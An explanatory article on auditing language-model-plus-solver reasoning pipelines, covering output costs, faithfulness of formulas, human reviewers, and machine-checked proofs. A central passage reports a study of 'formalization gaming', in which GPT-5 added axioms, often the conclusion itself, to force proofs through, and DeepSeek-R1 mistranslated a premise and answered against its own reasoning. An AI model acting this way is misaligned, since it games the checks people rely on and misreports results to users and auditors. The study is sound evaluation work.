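Few studies directly compare how much computation each method needs, but there is evidence on how much text each must produce. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in a simplified mathematical model of a language model, the chain of thought for three tasks must grow at least in proportion to the input. One task is to decide whether a path connects two points in a network, which amounts to chaining simple if-then rules. In experiments, frontier models showed the same pattern and failed when limited to less reasoning text.

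Even with a solver, a model that formalizes a text writes more as the text gets longer. A solver could reduce how much the model writes on problems with a short description and a long search. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5 wrote about 40,000 tokens per puzzle on five hard versions of Keen, a number-grid puzzle, and solved none of them.

Limits on output can also distort comparisons. In *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (2026), models without tools mostly solved over 90% of small Zebra puzzles, but their accuracy dropped sharply on large ones. Logic.py, a system that uses a solver, did worse on small puzzles, but its accuracy dropped less as the puzzles grew. However, most of the tests capped each response at 4,096 tokens, about a tenth of what GPT-5 used on the hard Keen puzzles, so some models may have hit the cap on puzzles they could otherwise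 have solved.

A solver pipeline can use more compute than the alternative if it needs many attempts per problem, as Draft-and-Prune does. Training a model with a solver shifts the extra compute from answering to training. Ali and colleagues report that small models trained with SPRING beat Logic-LM on three puzzle collections without calling a solver when they answer.

Another way to save compute is to write the solver once and reuse it. *ReaComp* (2026) turned language models' reasoning on example tasks into symbolic programs that solved new tasks of the same kind without calling a model. On hard tasks, the programs matched or beat frontier models. This suits an organization with thousands of similar problems, but not someone checking a single contract.

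## Auditing a modular pipeline

A system that gets 95% of test problems right can still be wrong about the one contract a user cares about. To find out whether a particular answer is right, someone has to audit it by checking the records behind it. A pipeline with separate stages makes this possible if each stage saves what it passes to the next.

### The record at each stage

| Stage | Record | Question for the auditor | Who can answer | What stays hidden |
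|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | The exact text and question | Is this the complete, current text? | Whoever supplied it | Anything lost before the text reached the system |
| Vocabulary | Each predicate and name, with its intended meaning | Does each concept have exactly one symbol? | Someone who knows the subject | Whether the model kept to those meanings |
| Formulas | Each formula next to its sentence | Do the two mean the same? | Someone who knows the subject and reads logic | Why the model chose this formula |
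| Background axioms | Each axiom and its source | Is it true here, and may the system assume it? | A subject expert, such as a lawyer for a contract | Axioms that nobody thought to add |
| Proof | A certificate, a countermodel or a time-out | Does every step follow? | A checking program | Whether the formulas are faithful |
| Answer | The proved formula and the reported sentence | Do they match? | Anyone who can read both | How a model arrived at its wording |

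An auditor has the least to read when working backwards from the answer. A long text may produce two hundred formulas, but the proof of one answer might use only six. If the answer is a wrong "yes" and the text is complete, the mistake must be in those six, in the formula for the conclusion, or in the reporting, because the proof would work without the other formulas.

Comparing a formula with its sentence takes the most skill. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) provides a checklist for language models that judge formulas, which a person could also use. It covers the order of arguments, the direction of each "if", the scope of negations and quantifiers, the connectives, and any numbers. The judge also has to copy out the words that each formula translates, which makes it harder to approve a formula just because it looks sensible.

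### Tracing a wrong "yes"

Suppose the text about Mia also mentions that Leo is a student, and the pipeline answers that Leo received a certificate. Nothing in the text supports this. An auditor could trace the mistake as follows:

1. The proved formula is ∃z(Certificate(z) ∧ Received(leo,z)), which matches the reported answer, so the reporting is fine.
2. A checking program accepts the proof, so the prover is not at fault.
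3. The proof uses two formulas, Student(leo) and ∀x(Student(x) → ∃z(Certificate(z) ∧ Received(x,z))), and no background axioms.
4. The first formula matches its sentence. The second should translate "Every student who passed an exam received a certificate", but it leaves out the exam.
5. The auditor puts the exam back into the rule and reruns the prover. It can no longer prove that Leo received a certificate, or that he didn't, and the answer changes to "unknown".
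6. The auditor looks up every other answer whose proof used the faulty rule and reruns those too. Mia's certificate survives, now with a proof that mentions her exam.

The rerun confirms that the faulty rule caused the wrong answer. It doesn't show whether the formulas this proof never used are correct. A model that dropped one condition may have dropped others, so the auditor should also check the other conditional rules.

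When the pipeline wrongly answers "unknown", there is no proof to narrow the search for the mistake, but a countermodel can help. If the language model has written AlgebraExam in one formula and Exam in another, the countermodel will contain an algebra exam that isn't an exam, which a reader may notice. Most of the countermodel's other oddities, such as a student who is also a certificate, are unrelated to the mistake.

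### The proof stops before the final sentence

A proof certificate covers a formula, not an English sentence such as "Mia received a certificate", so a step outside the proof has to connect the two. If a fixed rule turns "proof found" into "yes", an auditor needs to check that rule only once, but if a language model writes the final sentence, the auditor has to check every answer. In the contract study, the verdicts in the models' answers often differed from the solver's results.

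Plain-language explanations of solver output can also misstate what the solver found. *Autoformalizing Natural Language to First-Order Logic* (Lalwani, Kim et al., 2025) describes a pipeline that detects fallacies and lets people check and edit its intermediate steps. Because solver output is hard to read, a language model rewords each counterexample. One example in the paper is the argument that all tall people like cheese because one tall man loves it. Any countermodel to the paper's formula must contain a tall person who does not like cheese, but the language model's explanation describes a tall woman named Jane as having "no constraint" about cheese, which is a weaker claim. The verdict is still right, but someone who reads only the explanation does not see the solver's actual counterexample.

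### Valid proofs from unfaithful formulas

The proof about Leo was valid, and a checker would accept it every time, although the formalization was unfaithful.

*Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) gives a rough estimate of how often steps that pass a solver's check have been mistranslated into logic. The study checked reasoning steps with the solver Z3, then compared the formulas with the original wording by hand for a random sample of 50 steps that had passed. Of these translations, 46 were faithful, three were stronger than the original claim, and one changed the meaning. Because the sample is small, the true share of faithful translations could be anywhere from about 81% to 97%.

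An overly strong translation of a step's conclusion does harm when a later step uses it as a premise and proves something that the original reasoning doesn't support. It does no harm in the step that proves it, because faithful premises that entail the stronger claim also entail the weaker original.

Some unfaithful formulas are much cruder. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) reviewed 145 statements that models had written in the proof language Lean and that had failed a faithfulness check. It confirmed 132 as translation errors. Some of these were true whatever their symbols meant, and others had conditions that could never all hold, which made them true regardless of their conclusions. Such statements are easy to prove, so a pipeline that checks only for a successful proof would accept them.

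### One pass or two

A model that writes both the formulas and the proof could make any conclusion provable by adding a convenient axiom. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kyuhee Kim, Auguste Poiroux and Antoine Bosselut tested whether models do this. They call it formalization gaming and define it as an unfaithful formalization that allows a proof where a faithful one would not. The definition depends only on the result, not on what the model intended.

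GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, two reasoning models from 2025, were tested on 203 problems from FOLIO and 100 from Multi-LogiEval, a collection of multi-step reasoning questions. In the first experiments, the model chose the predicates, wrote the premises as Lean axioms and the conclusion as a theorem, and proved the theorem or its negation, all in one pass. If the code didn't compile, the model saw the error messages and could try again, up to three attempts in all.

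The one-pass experiments came in three versions. In the first, the model chose its own answer. In the second, the researchers told it which answer to prove and ran each problem twice, once for "true" and once for "false". If both proofs succeed, something is wrong with a formalization or with the problem. The third version added a hint that a literal translation might not be enough.

Between 87% and 99% of the code compiled, and Kim and colleagues found no systematic gaming. When asked to prove a particular answer, the models reported failure in 40% to 76% of cases, as they should when that answer is wrong. They proved both opposing answers for 7 to 11 of the FOLIO problems, depending on the model and the version. Most of these problems had contradictory premises, such as a story in which James both works and doesn't work in the lab. Without the faulty problems, the count fell to between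 0 and 4. On Multi-LogiEval, the count was between 3 and 11, partly because some of the questions are ambiguous.

The hint had some effect. Among wrong answers, 35% had an unfaithful formalization with the hint and 16% without it, though this compares just 17 cases with 12.

The evidence against gaming is weaker for correct answers. The researchers concentrated on wrong answers and double successes, and had Claude Opus 4.5 judge the formalizations. They checked 50 of its judgments by hand and found six missed errors and some false alarms. In one of the missed errors, DeepSeek-R1 had formalized "a design by Max" in the conclusion as a design that Max adores. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning had arrived at "uncertain", but it answered "true", and the correct answer was "false".

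Next, they separated formalization from proof. In the first call, the model wrote the axioms and the theorem, with a placeholder for the proof. In the second, it received this formalization and the original text, with instructions to add a proof without changing the axioms. The table gives the FOLIO results, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Method | Final code compiled | Right, among compiled | Right, among "true" and "false" answers | Same answer in all three runs |
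|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | One pass | 98.2% | 85.3% | 93.8% | 93.6% |
| GPT-5 | Two stages | 81.6% | 69.9% | 70.5% | 71.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | One pass | 94.6% | 86.6% | 93.9% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Two stages | 85.7% | 76.4% | 78.2% | 68.3% |

Despite the instructions, GPT-5 added axioms in the second stage in 107 of the 909 runs on the two collections. The researchers set aside two cases with faulty problems and classified the remaining 105. In 59, the new axiom was the conclusion itself. In 17 it was common knowledge, in 13 it had no basis in the text, and in 12 it contradicted the other axioms, so any conclusion could be derived. GPT-5 seems to have added axioms as a last resort. On problems where it did so in only some runs, it averaged 2.06 attempts in those runs and 1.31 in the others.

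DeepSeek-R1 changed the axioms only twice, but its two-stage proofs still led to 111 wrong "true" or "false" answers, not many fewer than GPT-5's 127. Some of these came from faulty problems, but where the model was at fault, the mistake was usually already in the first-stage formulas.

In one FOLIO problem, a premise states that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympics. Deriving the conclusion requires a rule that whoever wins the most medals at the place where an event is held wins the most at that event, but neither model wrote this rule.

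- GPT-5 translated the premise faithfully, as a statement about a place. It couldn't complete the proof, so it added the conclusion as an axiom. Lean accepted the result, but GPT-5 then reported "uncertain".
- DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as a statement about the last Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion. Its reasoning noted that this reading would make the theorem trivial. It reported "true".

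The official answer is "true", so a test would mark DeepSeek-R1 correct despite its mistranslation. It would mark GPT-5 wrong, even though GPT-5 translated the premise correctly and did not use the axiom it had invented.

### Which errors the separation exposes

People often defend modular systems by arguing that separate stages make errors visible. Kim and colleagues' results support this for one kind of error, GPT-5's additions to the axioms in the second stage. Because the axioms are formally recorded before and after that stage, a program can easily compare the two records and find every addition.

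The first stage has no earlier formal record to check against because its input is English, so a reader or another model has to compare the formula with the sentence. Anyone who does this for DeepSeek-R1's mistake about the medals can see the error, because the formula leaves out Tokyo. But nothing in the pipeline prompts anyone to look. The axioms never changed, the proof was valid, the answer was right, and the automated judge missed the error.

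Separating the stages also made the results worse, at least in this design. If the first stage produced a bad formalization, the second could not send it back and could finish the task only by adding an axiom. A safer pipeline would accept only the proof from the second stage and attach it to the saved formulas. If the proof failed, the pipeline would return the problem to the formalization stage or to a person. This would prevent GPT-5 from adding axioms but would not prevent DeepSeek-R1's mistranslations.

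The last column of the table shows that the two-stage models gave the same answer in all three runs for only about 70% of the FOLIO problems. In one run, "Someone either advertises cleverly or offers discounts" was translated into a formula with ∃, and in another into a formula with ∀. The pipeline therefore has to save the formulas, because an auditor who has only the prompt and runs it again may get different formulas from those behind the original answer.

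### Whether people can use the record

All of this assumes that someone can read a formula and notice that it is wrong. Formulas in temporal logic state what must happen and when, and some papers describe them as interpretable by humans. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) looked for evidence of this in 25 such papers and found that none had tested the claim on anyone other than its authors.

They then ran their own test with 62 people, 13 of whom knew formal methods well. Participants saw a small game of capture the flag and a set of formulas restricting how a robot team could move. They had to decide whether all plans that satisfied the formulas would win, some would lose, or no plan could satisfy the formulas. They earned extra money for correct answers.

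On average, participants got 45% right. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned towards "valid", and were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed the team to lose. Their confidence was nearly the same whether they were right or wrong. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better but tended to be overconfident. Replacing the symbols with English words, or drawing the formulas as a decision tree, made no clear difference.

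The task was harder than most auditing. Participants had to imagine every plan the formulas allowed, while an auditor can compare one formula with one sentence. The bias towards approval is still worrying, because an auditor must find the formulas that should not pass.

Earlier experiments, which Siu and colleagues review, tested only people with some training. In one, students in a course on formal specification recognized symbols correctly 89% of the time, but interpreted logical implications correctly only 79% of the time and incomplete operations 63%. In another, people translating between English and temporal logic made many mistakes writing formulas but tended to do well putting formulas into English. If that carries over to first-order logic, auditors might do better to write down what a formula means before they look at the original sentence.

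There is far more data on how people write formulas. Grade Grinder is a program that marks exercises from the textbook *Language, Proof and Logic*, in which students translate sentences about blocks into first-order logic with a fixed vocabulary. *Evaluating LLMs Capabilities at Natural Language to Logic Translation*, by Brunello, Ferrarese and colleagues, analysed about 16 million Grade Grinder answers from 50,608 students. On average, 86% of first attempts were correct, ranging from 95% for the easiest group of sentences to 47% for the two hardest sentences. The success rate was 75% for sentences with "at least" and 78% for those with "unless" or "only if". A typical mistake is to translate "b is smaller than a" as Larger(b,a).

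Although these are learners, and writing a formula is a different task from checking one, a person who would write the wrong formula for "only if" is unlikely to object when a model writes the same one. *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (2025) warns that language models often write formal statements so plausible that even an expert may need time to find the error.

No study described here measures how often trained reviewers catch wrong formulas in a pipeline like LINC's. An organization could measure this for its own reviewers by planting known errors among the formulas they check. It could also have a model flag doubtful formulas for them to read first, as Brunello and colleagues propose.

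### Proofs that nobody reads

Mathematicians now accept some proofs that no person has read. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with the language model Claude. As Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, he released no paper, only Lean source code. The code ran to 17 million lines. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) and said they looked forward to work that would explain its new ideas.

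The certification follows much the same steps as an audit of a pipeline:

- **The statement.** The hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematical library, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
- **The match.** Volunteers put that statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that it was exactly what the code proved.
- **The axioms.** Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. A conclusion smuggled in as an axiom, as in GPT-5's proofs, would have shown up here.
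- **The proof.** Several independently written checkers accepted it.

The checkers also needed auditing. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that people found a number of bugs in Lean's core and in other checkers in 2026, as AI models became good at finding them. Breitner wrote a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, and it was one of those used on the Riemann proof.

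A proof can be checkable without being readable, as long as people can read what it proves. For the Riemann hypothesis, people only had to trust a short statement and the definitions behind it. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that Mathlib has over 100,000 definitions and more than 700 contributors. Many people have built on its basic definitions, so they have had many chances to notice a mistake in one.

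Newer areas of mathematics lack this advantage. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, describes a machine-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, most of them not in Mathlib, and the post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the definitions of the exceptional groups carefully. The author considers the proof's existence by far the best evidence that the statement is right. This reasoning makes sense for a famous theorem, since a mistake in a definition would probably make the statement false and therefore impossible to prove. It is much less reassuring for ordinary text, where nobody knows in advance which conclusions should be provable.

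A correct statement can also cover less than a reader expects. OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its mathematical results in October 2026. By Xena's count, the code for about 38 of them does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" could easily assume so.

Software verification has the same limit. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 test programs, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a model of one type of processor running Linux. Under those conditions, the programs will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal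 check. The proven property doesn't include correct output, so a library that decodes an image with the wrong colours could still satisfy it.

But it is at least clear what the proofs cover, because a crash means the same thing in all 123 libraries and experts can define it once. A pipeline that reads contracts needs new definitions of "confidential information" or "permitted purpose" for each document, and the auditor is often the first person to check them.
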